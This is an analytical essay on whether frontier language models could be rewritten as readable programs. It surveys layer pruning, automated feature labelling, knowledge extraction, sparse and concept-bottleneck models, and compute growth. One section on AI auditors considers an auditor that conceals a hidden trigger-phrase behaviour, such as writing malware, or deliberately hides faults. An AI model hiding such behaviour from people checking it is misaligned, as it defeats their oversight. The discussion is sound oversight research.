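Removing layers damaged arithmetic and coding skills as well as writing. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama could make it fail at sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, even when the test checked only the first token of the answer. Other models could no longer balance brackets in code after losing certain layers. Shrestha and colleagues don't rule out that more training might eventually restore these abilities. But they also tested a model that other researchers had cut to half its depth and then retrained on about 94 billion tokens. Even after further training on the original model's answers, it scored only about half as high as the original on the mathematics problems.

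Multiple-choice tests, like those Hayes and colleagues used, can therefore make a damaged model look nearly intact. Perplexity can also be misleading. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) used small trained corrections to repair models after 3-bit rounding. Correcting only the lower half of the layers gave the best perplexity but worse results on a broad knowledge test.

### Does repair preserve the original model?

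Repair can make a model better at predicting text while making it less like the original. The same can happen without repair. Inserting the autoencoder from *ScopeSAE* (2026) lowered the model's loss, but the KL divergence from the original's predictions was more than four times as high as with a standard autoencoder. The researchers explain that their autoencoder drops parts of the vector that don't help prediction, which moves probability towards the correct token and away from the original model's answer.

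Tan and colleagues had a similar result with a small network trained to predict a chaotic physical system. They replaced its central block with equations and then fine-tuned the rest of the network. The original network was the most accurate on the trajectory used for training, but the versions with equations did much better on average over 200 new trajectories. The equations removed errors that the original network makes, so an auditor who studied the equations would miss those errors.

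For an audit, training the altered model to match the original's probabilities, as Chen, Engels and Tegmark did, is better than training it on text. But the adapters change weights throughout the network, so the readable parts describe the altered model, not the original. That is enough only for someone who plans to replace the original with the altered model.

Repair also becomes less useful as a transcription nears completion. When Llama-3.1-8B had seven autoencoders inserted, all 32 layers still had their attention heads and MLP blocks, and the adapters could adjust any of them. A full transcription has no learned components left to compensate for the errors. Researchers could still tune the constants in its equations, but they would have to fix the remaining errors by writing better rules.

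## Does cheap AI labour remove the bottleneck?

The best reason to distrust the historical record is that people had to write the rules. Specialists and knowledge engineers were scarce and slow, and a system like XCON took years of their work. Language models can now write rules, programs and labels for very little money, so if labour was the only bottleneck, the record is a poor guide to what happens next.

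But transcribing a model involves proposing a description of each part, checking it, fitting the parts together and understanding the whole. Proposing descriptions now takes very little effort. Checking them is easy when they are programs and much harder when they are sentences. Fitting the parts together and understanding the result are still difficult, and AI labour has so far helped less with them.

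### What a rule costs now

The library of attention programs from Hayes and colleagues cost $150, or 9 cents per program, and that total covered several thousand candidates. If a person-year costs $200,000, a rule cost about $3,600 at XCON's later pace of 56 new rules per person-year. At 9 cents each, the million rules imagined earlier for a frontier model would cost $90,000.

DEC was paying for rules that worked, whereas many of the programs fit their attention heads poorly. In BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, most heads had low overlap with every program in the library. More attempts help only if some are right and a computer can identify the correct ones.

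LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, show how well this can work. They studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, where the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. They gave a language model a correct program for the puzzle and one wrong answer, and asked for small edits that would make the program produce that answer. Then they ran every edited program and kept only those whose output matched the wrong answer exactly. The method explained 49% of the human errors they considered and about half of those made by AI models. On the puzzles with hand-written reference programs, it explained 52.5% of human errors, while trying all 16 million single-line edits explained only 26%.

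This is encouraging for an auditor, who needs rules that reproduce mistakes. But each program only had to match one answer, and at least half of the explained errors had two or more matching programs. A transcriber would have to find the program that also matches the network on every other input.

### From labels to tested labels

Automated labelling of a network's parts began in earnest in 2023, when OpenAI researchers showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and asked what the passages had in common. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity on other text from that explanation alone. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.16 between predicted and real activity for a sample of 400 neurons. In 2024, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues released an open pipeline for labelling sparse features in bulk and introduced cheaper ways to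 score the labels (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*).

Newer systems test labels and revise them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then uses the failures to improve the label. One feature's first label was about understanding technology and troubleshooting, but the revised label correctly described the feature as responding to informal French.

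A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because each original label was ranked against up to four revised ones. With four revised labels, one of them would rank first 80% of the time by chance if all five labels were equally good.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tests an agent that describes both what activates a feature and what the feature makes the model more likely to write, using 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. The score for input descriptions combines how often a feature responds to prompts that fit the description with how often it stays inactive on near misses. The agent scored 91.4% on inputs, against 78.3% for an earlier agent, and 66.7% on outputs, against 27.8% for an older method. On 25 features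 and with no budget limit, Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, scored 94.0% on inputs and 54.8% on outputs, but used almost 18 times as many tokens.

A rule must describe both what a feature responds to and what it promotes. Among 215 features with good descriptions of both, the two had different meanings in 71% of cases. One feature responded to tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. A reader who saw only the label "tourism" would not know what the feature does.

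To estimate the cost of labelling a large model, suppose its transcription had 30 million parts, the number of features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The lowest cost estimates come from *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a small structured language. The table's figures for Liu and colleagues' agent use an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

| Work | Cost per part | Cost for 30 million parts |
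|---|---|---|
| *Semantic Regexes*, one label from GPT-4o-mini | $0.0002 | $6,000 |
| *Semantic Regexes*, one label from GPT-4o | $0.0034 | $100,000 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, label with tests and revisions | $0.006 to $0.13 | $180,000 to $3.9 million |
| Hayes and colleagues, one program | $0.09 | $2.7 million |
| Liu and colleagues, input and output labels | 758,000 tokens | $23 million |

A large AI company could afford any of these. It is less clear whether the labels would be accurate enough to run in place of the features. In the test by Liu and colleagues, an input label passes if it is right on 80% of matching prompts and 80% of near misses. To replace a feature, a label must be right more than 99.9% of the time when the feature is absent. Near misses are harder than ordinary text, so some of these labels may be that precise in normal use, but the score doesn't measure that.

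### Who checks the labels?

People can't check labels by hand at this scale. *DECODE* (2026) calls manual inspection infeasible even for ordinary dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144 features. It also points out that the language models that write the labels are prone to writing unfaithful ones, and that the usual scorers are language models too.

Chen found that a high score can be very weak evidence that a label is accurate. In a common test, an AI scorer reads a label and some passages with certain words marked, and decides whether the marked words fit the label. In stored tests of GPT-2 features, AI scorers were right 83.8% of the time, averaged over matching and non-matching passages. A rule that ignored the label and counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time. The software that built the tests had put an average of 3.6 marks on passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 on the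 others.

That rule needed the number of marks in the inactive passages. A version without this information still beat the AI scorers on 500 new features, 90.2% to 84.4%. Chen did not find that the scorers were exploiting the marks or that published rankings of features were wrong. The labels also contained some real information. On ordinary text without these clues, a scorer's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the real activity when it read the right label and at 0.01 when it read another feature's. But 0.33 is far too low for a replacement part. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the testing pipeline account for most of the variation in such scores.

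A better test is to replace the part with its description and run the model, but this is cheap only when the description is a program. Descriptions written as sentences need a separate prediction for every feature at every token. With 30 million features, testing on 10,000 tokens would take 300 billion predictions. If each prediction used 100 tokens at $1 per million tokens, the test would cost $30 million.

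Turning each sentence into code first would avoid most of that cost. *CogRSI* (2026) does this for AI-written rules about what the characters in a story believe. Two language models that did not write the rules each translate them into code, and a program compares the translations' answers with a formal model's on about 85,000 questions. If the translations agree with each other but not with the formal model, the rule is wrong. A rule passes only if it has no such errors and the translations agree on at least 80% of the questions, so ambiguous wording fails too. A transcriber could use the original network in place of the formal model. But a label such as "polite refusal" has no obvious short translation into code, unless the code calls another neural network.

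### Writing out what a model knows

Facts may take up most of a transcription, and a series of projects has tried to extract them automatically. The first was GPTKB, which Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. Their program starts with the engineer Vannevar Bush and prompts the model for as many facts about him as it can produce, written as triples of subject, relation and object. It then repeats the process for each named thing that appears as an object, such as MIT.

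*GPTKB v1.5* (2025) repeated this with a stronger model. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents GPTKB 2.0, which is also designed to identify, as it builds the knowledge base, when two names refer to the same thing and when one name refers to several.

| Database | Model | Statements | API cost | Time | Judged true |
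|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | $3,500 | 27 hours | 31% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | $14,136 | 18 days | 75% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | $6,992 | 70 days | 94.5% |

Part of the improvement in accuracy may come from different ways of checking. In the first project, an AI judge saw only short search results and classified another 61% of statements as plausible. Still, GPTKB 2.0 was far cheaper than hand-built databases, at about $0.0002 per statement compared with a 2018 estimate of $2 to $6. Its accuracy is also close to what users expect. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) attributes part of the success of Yago, a widely used database, to accuracy above 95%, and reports that Google held back another database partly because its accuracy fell short of 99%.

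A faithful transcription would also have to include the model's mistakes, though, and the model's output can vary between runs. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) extracted GPT-4.1-mini's knowledge of ancient Babylon ten times with the same settings. Any two runs shared only about a third of their named entities by exact match, though 58% had a close match in meaning. Extraction finished every time in English but was still running after 96 hours in Italian, German and French, often because the model kept generating longer names for things it had already listed. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million statements about Babylon, mostly invented, when Giordano and Razniewski stopped it.

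GPTKB also records most marriages in only one direction. Of its 318,000 statements about who is married to whom, only 8,000 also appear the other way round. A transcriber can't simply add the missing statements, because a model may be able to state a fact in one direction but not in the other.

Different names for the same thing cause further trouble. Without the new step that matches names, the database would have listed 365 members of the eurozone. With it, the database listed 30, while the real number is 21. The step is slow because each new name has to be compared with those already in the database. Names added at the same moment, such as "Munich" and "Munich, Germany", would not be compared with each other, so the program has to hold some back. GPTKB 2.0 added statements about 160 times more slowly than the first version, though it also used different models and a different way of sending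 requests. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) found that matching names takes about eight times as many model calls per statement, and that only 78% of a sample of merges were correct. The old problem of keeping rules consistent therefore remains, but it now takes computing time instead of experts' time.

Speed would matter far more at full scale. At the capacity Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model could store about one such statement for every four weights, so a trillion-weight model filled with them would hold about 250 billion. Extracting them would cost about $45 million at GPTKB 2.0's prices and take around 1,250 years at its speed. Running more of the work in parallel would make this much faster, if someone could solve the matching problem.

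None of these databases has replaced any weights. They record a model's answers to prompts, which reveal only part of the information stored in the model. To turn such a database into a transcription, someone would have to remove the corresponding facts from the network, connect the database in their place and measure the loss.

### What research agents can and cannot do

Agents improve quickly when a program can score their work. Liu and colleagues' agent saved its successful revisions as written advice for later features. After practising on 120 features, it passed every test for 92% of new ones, up from 58%.

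An explanation is harder to score when it covers many parts working together. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on six circuits, which are groups of components that perform a task together. One circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent received a list of the components, ran experiments on each one and described that component's role. A language model then grouped components with similar roles.

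The descriptions were often close to those that human experts had published. But a system that was given one fixed set of results and answered immediately did about as well, so the agent's own experiments brought no consistent gain. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, had also memorized the published analysis of the Mary and John circuit, down to the numbers of individual heads. The agent's score on that circuit barely fell until the researchers had replaced more than 70% of the evidence with noise, but it did fall after that, so memorization can't explain the whole score.

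The answer key was also unreliable. Experts had described one head as attending to the previous token, but on a broader sample of text the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

To avoid relying on an answer key, Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of pairs of heads. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's predictions. On all five circuits they tested this way, the agent's groups were on average better than random ones and worse than the experts'. Claude Opus 4.1 is a 2025 model, and newer ones would probably do better. But a frontier model has no published answer key, and the swapping test checks only whether the grouping makes sense, not whether the descriptions are right.

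Better tools might help, but Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading a network's internal activity give interpretability agents no clear gains, and that these agents can also work from the model's behaviour alone.

### A transcription that only an AI can read

Suppose AI systems wrote a 100-million-line program that closely reproduced a frontier model, but no person could follow it. The program might still be useful if other AI systems could search it for dangerous behaviour. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) takes a step towards this by designing models of data for AI agents to read. Models that were easier for agents to interpret also helped them do better on later tasks, but it is unclear whether people would find the same models readable.

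The main objection is that people would then have to trust the auditor, which is itself an untranscribed network. It might misread the program, share blind spots with the AI that wrote it, or deliberately hide something. If the auditor were transcribed first, people would still have to trust whatever audited that transcription.

How serious this is depends on what the auditor reports. If it reports a line that makes the model write malware whenever a certain phrase appears, an engineer can test this by typing in the phrase, without having to trust the auditor. Even an unreliable auditor can therefore be valuable. If an auditor reports that the program contains no such line, the engineer has no similar test to run, and can't tell from the report whether the auditor missed a line or concealed one.

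Spot checks don't solve this. If an engineer checks 300 randomly chosen parts and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. A program with 30 million parts could still contain up to 300,000 mistakes, and a deliberately hidden behaviour might need only a few. Several auditors are better than one if they miss different problems. Two auditors that each miss 10% of problems would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but up to 10% if they were not. Models trained on similar text may well miss similar problems.

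An unreadable transcription could therefore help people find and repair faults, but it would do much less to make them confident that no others remain. Even for finding faults, it would have to be more useful to an AI auditor than the original network, which the auditor can already query and experiment on.

### Would proofs remove the need for trust?

A small, ordinary program can check every step of a formal proof, so it doesn't matter whether an honest person, a careless AI or a hostile one wrote it. An auditor that claimed "no input makes this program do X" would have to supply a proof, and people would need to trust only the checker and their own statement of X.

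The property to be proved is easy to state exactly for arithmetic, such as "the program adds any two binary numbers correctly", but hard to state for most of what people worry about. For example, "the model never helps anyone build a weapon" is hard to define because whether an answer helps depends on the reader and what they already know. Developers could train a classifier to recognise harmful answers and prove that the program never produces one that the classifier flags, but the guarantee would depend on how good the classifier is, and the classifier is also a learned network. Narrower properties are more promising, such as "the program never sends a payment without a valid approval code", but engineers can often enforce those with a few lines of ordinary code around the model, without transcribing it.

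Cheap AI labour could make proofs much easier to find, but it can't produce a short proof where none exists. It also would not remove the structureless errors that weakened Gross and colleagues' proofs about small transformers.

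## Would training models to be readable change the forecast?

Transcribers usually start with a model trained only to predict well, and have to work with whatever structure training produced. Developers could instead restrict a model during training so that its parts are readable.

Training models to be readable could satisfy the forecast if one of the ten most capable models were readable, because most of its transcription would already exist. A readable model could also learn to imitate a frontier model closely enough to replace it. But a readable model that merely scores as well as a frontier model is not a transcription of it, because the two may make different mistakes. Such a model could suit Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, but an auditor would learn very little from it about hidden faults in a model already in use.

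### Transformers that convert to Python

Decompiling an ordinary transformer means pruning away a huge number of possible connections. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoided this by restricting a transformer so tightly that software could convert it directly to Python after training:

- Each component writes its result to its own named variable instead of adding it to a shared vector.
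- Most attention heads find the nearest token where a chosen variable has a matching value, and copy one value from it. Other heads count the matches.
- Each MLP block is a lookup table, usually with two variables as inputs.

During training, the model uses weighted mixtures of the possible choices, which training can adjust in small steps. The weights gradually shift until each choice is either used fully or not at all.

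The best models had one to three layers, and most of the tasks used lists of at most eight tokens. Accuracy was above 99% on five of seven tasks. One model also labelled names in news sentences slightly better than a standard transformer did. But the restricted models fell behind on longer inputs with larger vocabularies, by more than 50% in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, because they could write perfect programs by hand for many tasks where training failed to find one.

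The programs were also fairly hard to read. A program that sorts lists of up to eight tokens had about 300 lines, not counting the learned weights that combine its variables into an answer. One of its heads attends to a 1 when filling the first places in the list and to a 4 when filling later ones.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) finds that the usual score, the share of correct output tokens, can hide how often whole answers are wrong.

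| Task | Tokens right | Complete answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition with hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Better training data later raised accuracy on addition to 76.3% of complete answers. Making the choices all or nothing can also ruin a good model. At one point in training, an addition model got 90.5% of complete answers right, while the Python program extracted from it got 14.2% right.

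Reading the code did help explain one fault. A program that counts how often each value appears passed every sampled test, but a verifier found it output six for seven copies of the number 4. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but had no label for seven, because that answer never appeared in its training data. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, which then got all 335,922 possible inputs right.

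The ranking task was harder to explain. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but one program answered 4, 1, 1. It counted the two 3s correctly, but based on that count, its learned weights subtracted 8.1 from the score for answering 3 and added 2.1 to the score for answering 1. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why finding two 3s should count against the answer 3. Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes like this one but did not recover the whole ranking method.

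### Models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a looser restriction that still let them train language models. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which researchers could trace individually.

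Most of the models had eight layers and learned to predict Python code. To test how readable they were, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They held everything outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

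The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The prediction was correct, and very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. The forecast's reader would have to make this kind of prediction.

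However, these explanations cover very little of each model. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation uses only nine of them. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests single weights instead of circuits for chosen tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have a meaning of their own, far more than in ordinary models. This result is more relevant to a full transcription, which has to explain every part.

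Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. A sparse model trained with a frontier model's computing budget would therefore be about as good as an ordinary model trained on 0.1–1% of that budget, while the forecast requires 50%. Part of the reason is that AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. The researchers expect improvements, but they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

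### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues also tried to make a sparse model that matches an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge converts the ordinary model's vector into the sparse model's vector and back.

Training rewards accurate conversions between the two models. It also runs hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, penalising any difference from the ordinary model's predictions. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of blocks from the two models, but even four-layer models allow 256 mixtures, so each hybrid switches models only once. If the sparse model matched the original closely enough, researchers could discard the bridges and run it alone in the original's place.

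The results so far come from two edits to a four-layer model. In the first, the researchers took a string that began with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark. When they carried that change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to end the string with a single mark. In the second, they changed a signal that distinguishes `while True`, which needs a colon, from `return True`, which doesn't. The ordinary model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

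These edits suggest that the two models represent some of the same things in corresponding places, but they don't measure how often the models choose the same token. Even without bridges, sparse and ordinary models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two ordinary models trained from different random starting points. A bridged model would have to match the original much more closely than that to count as a transcription.

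Bridging to a frontier model would also require a very large sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. That could help an auditor investigate those behaviours, but it would not rule out exceptions elsewhere.

### Predictions that pass through named concepts

It takes much less compute to leave most of the transformer alone and restrict only its last step. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* did this for models of protein sequences, and the company Guide Labs has applied it to text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model, which means it fills in masked tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of always writing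 from left to right.

The transformer's final vector, $h$, normally goes straight to the matrix that scores each possible token. In Steerling-8B, it first passes through a concept module, which splits it into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without names, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the scoring step is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three terms. In an invented example, a score of 8.0 for "goalkeeper" consists of 3.0 from a football concept, 4.0 from unnamed concepts and 1.0 from the residual.

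To get the names, the researchers had a language model tag 44 million passages, then grouped the tags into concepts. They trained a second model to label the rest of the training text. Steerling-8B learned to predict both these labels and the missing tokens.

The module contains about 4% of the model's weights. The rest are in an ordinary 32-layer transformer, and the concepts don't explain how those layers identify a passage as being about football. Madsen and colleagues say that their kind of interpretability does not make the whole model understandable. They expect the module's share to fall below 1% in a frontier model. That would make it easier to add, but more than 99% of the weights would still need transcribing.

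### Does the cost stay fixed as models grow?

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had already said that this design imposes a "fixed tax". Madsen and colleagues tested the claim by training diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models, both with and without the concept module. At each of four compute budgets, they trained four to six sizes of each kind, adjusting the amount of text to keep total compute about the same. For each kind, they fitted a curve to the results at each budget to estimate the lowest possible loss, then fitted a power law to the four estimates. The table converts the exponents into the fall in loss expected from ten times as much compute.

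| Type of model | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 15.3% |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that concepts add a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. Guide Labs, in a web summary with the same title, describes the curves with and without concepts as parallel. But the fitted curves converge, and if they continued, the models with concepts would eventually be better than the ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest models. The concept module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights, which raises the loss of the smallest models and makes the later improvement look too steep. The results are good evidence against a rapidly growing penalty over the range tested, but they don't show that the penalty is fixed.

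The largest model, Steerling-8B, gives only an indirect test. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. If loss falls with compute at the rate assumed earlier for language models, that difference is equivalent to losing more than half of the training compute. But it only measures the error in the prediction. Measuring how much the concepts raise the loss would require an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text.

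Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models. It averaged 51.6% on seven tests, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 60.0% for Llama 3 8B. That result is respectable, because the six other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B trailed Llama 3 8B by more after instruction training, averaging 33.6% against 55.4% on a different set of tests. Some of the shortfall comes from choices unrelated to concepts, such as too little mathematics and code in the original training text. But these are all small models from early 2025 or before, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a readable model could match the frontier.

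### What remains in the residual

The residual makes the split exact no matter how little the concepts explain, as the error terms do in circuit tracing. During training, the researchers randomly dropped the residual to encourage the model to use its concepts.

They report that concepts account for 87.6% of the model's predictions, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts and is based on the size of each contribution, regardless of sign. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1. By this measure, concepts account for 9/10, or 90%, even though the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

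Removing the residual entirely is a better test of whether the concepts are enough. In a smaller model with about 1.5 billion weights, this lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense, from about 36% to 31%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because of this damage. The damage may shrink as models grow, but they fitted the trend in two ways, and concepts eventually account for 100% of predictions in one fit but only 86% in the other.

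The names may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts causing its decisions. The concepts do contribute directly to the scores, but a contribution from "sports" does not show that the model used the idea of sports as a reader would expect.

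Steering, which means adding a concept's vector inside the model, provides some evidence that the concepts have the right effects. Before the final stages of training, steering made a concept appear more strongly in the model's writing than asking for it in the prompt did, but the writing was worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active. Further training improved the results, partly by teaching the model to respond to added concepts.

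### Would frontier developers accept the cost?

Frontier developers currently have little reason to choose the weight-sparse design, because the model would be far behind its rivals and far more expensive to run. The forecast requires recovering half the compute, so the design's compute needs would have to fall from at least 100 times those of an ordinary model to about twice. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. These might contain circuits that researchers could look for in frontier models, but they would be far less capable than the top ten models.

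Developers could more plausibly accept a concept module. It adds few weights to a large model and lets them adjust the model's behaviour without retraining. But they would have to label their training text, as Guide Labs did for more than a trillion tokens. Guide Labs has launched a commercial platform, Clarity, based on Steerling-8B, but a company's use of its own design is weak evidence that its competitors will adopt it. Even if every frontier developer added such a module, the forecast would barely change, because the transformer underneath would be as hard to transcribe as before.

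## Is symbolic replacement keeping pace with frontier models?

So far, symbolic replacement is falling behind. In the experiments described above, the largest language model to have parts replaced with readable programs has 3 billion weights, and the programs replaced only 2–3% of them. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 to 15 trillion weights, or 500 to 5,000 times as many as that model. But the earliest of these experiments on language models dates only from 2025, and a single good method could quickly narrow the gap.

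### Milestones

The table separates readable replacements from sparse features, which still need labels and rules before they count as a transcription. It leaves out tests that used only one narrow kind of prompt.

| Year and study | Model | Weights | Share replaced | Replacement | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Symbols, whole network** | | | | | |
| 1993, Towell and Shavlik | Promoter network | About 3,000 | All | Rules | 99% agreement on training examples |
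| 2024, Michaud and colleagues | Small recurrent networks, one per task | Smallest that worked | All | Python | Perfect on 32 of 62 tasks |
| 2026, Huang and colleagues | Small transformers, one per task | One to four layers | All | D-RASP | At least 90% of inputs, on 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks |
| **Symbols, part of a language model** | | | | | |
| 2025, Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 160 million | Up to 2.9% | Sentences | Loss of a version trained on 10–15% of the data |
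| 2026, Hayes and colleagues | GPT-2 small to Llama-3B | 124 million to 3 billion | 2–3% | Python | Perplexity up 16% at best |
| 2026, Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 10.7% | Equations | Perplexity up 24% |
| **Sparse features, one layer** | | | | | |
| 2024, Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Undisclosed | Running vector at one layer | Autoencoder | 10% of compute recovered |
| **Sparse features or pieces, all layers** | | | | | |
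| 2025, Ameisen and colleagues | Small Anthropic model | Undisclosed | All MLP blocks | Transcoder | Same top token on 50% of hard prompts |
| 2025, Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | All MLP blocks | Transcoder | 21.7% reconstruction error |
| 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* | Four-layer transformer | 67 million | All attention and MLP matrices | Pieces of weight matrices | 8–12% of compute recovered |

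Researchers can now convert whole networks that learned their tasks from data, whereas the promoter network began as a set of textbook rules. That is real progress, but after 33 years the converted networks are still tiny and each does only one task. Nobody has yet accurately replaced a large share of a language model. Work on sparse features now covers every layer instead of just one, but the share of compute recovered has stayed near 10%, and the newer result comes from a far smaller model.

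### How fast the target is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year (90% interval 4 to 6) since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The largest training run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations.

Growth in model size is harder to measure because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the number of weights in their leading models. The compute figures for these models are also estimates and may change, as the writer Dror Poleg notes on a dashboard of Epoch AI's data. If developers increase weights and training text in equal proportion, a fivefold yearly increase in compute means about 2.2 times as many weights each year.

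The forecast allows the transcribed model to be up to two years old. This makes the target smaller but doesn't slow its growth, because two-year-old models are getting larger at the same rate as new ones. A transcription published at the end of 2030 would have to cover a model from the end of 2028 or later. On current trends, that model will have about 25 times the training compute of today's best and five times as many weights.

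With the exponent assumed earlier, a replacement method would also have to cause about 21% less damage each year to keep the same score.

Compute growth will probably slow before 2036. Training costs have been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply them by about 22,000. Epoch AI also notes that the top laboratories' compute has been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, partly because they have taken a larger share of it. Once they have most of the supply, their growth will depend on chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Even at that slower rate, a frontier model from the end of 2034 would be trained with about 1,500 times as much compute as one from today.

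### What else moves the target

Leading developers now release new models every few months, while interpretability research often uses much older ones. When Hayes and colleagues published their attention programs in June 2026, GPT-2 was seven years old. Part of the reason is that outsiders can't replace the components of a model whose weights are secret. Unless a model with public weights is in the top ten, only a developer's staff, or people they let in, could transcribe a frontier model. Anthropic's researchers published their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku within about five months of the model's release, which suggests that the delay isn't inevitable.

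Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. In Google's Gemma 4 26B, one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's test models, each layer has one expert that every token uses and 128 others, of which the router picks eight. The model has about 92,000 neurons per layer, compared with 21,504 in Gemma 3 27B, a model of about the same size that doesn't use mixture-of-experts. Only about 7,700 of the 92,000 are available to any one token.

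Gemma 4 26B has about twice as many neurons to describe as Gemma 3 27B, even though it has 30 layers rather than 62. A transcriber would also have fewer examples of each neuron and would need to replace a router. But each neuron may be easier to describe. In the earlier test of two-word phrases, the best neuron in an ordinary model almost never responded to the phrase itself, while in Gemma 4 it did so in 20.1% of cases.

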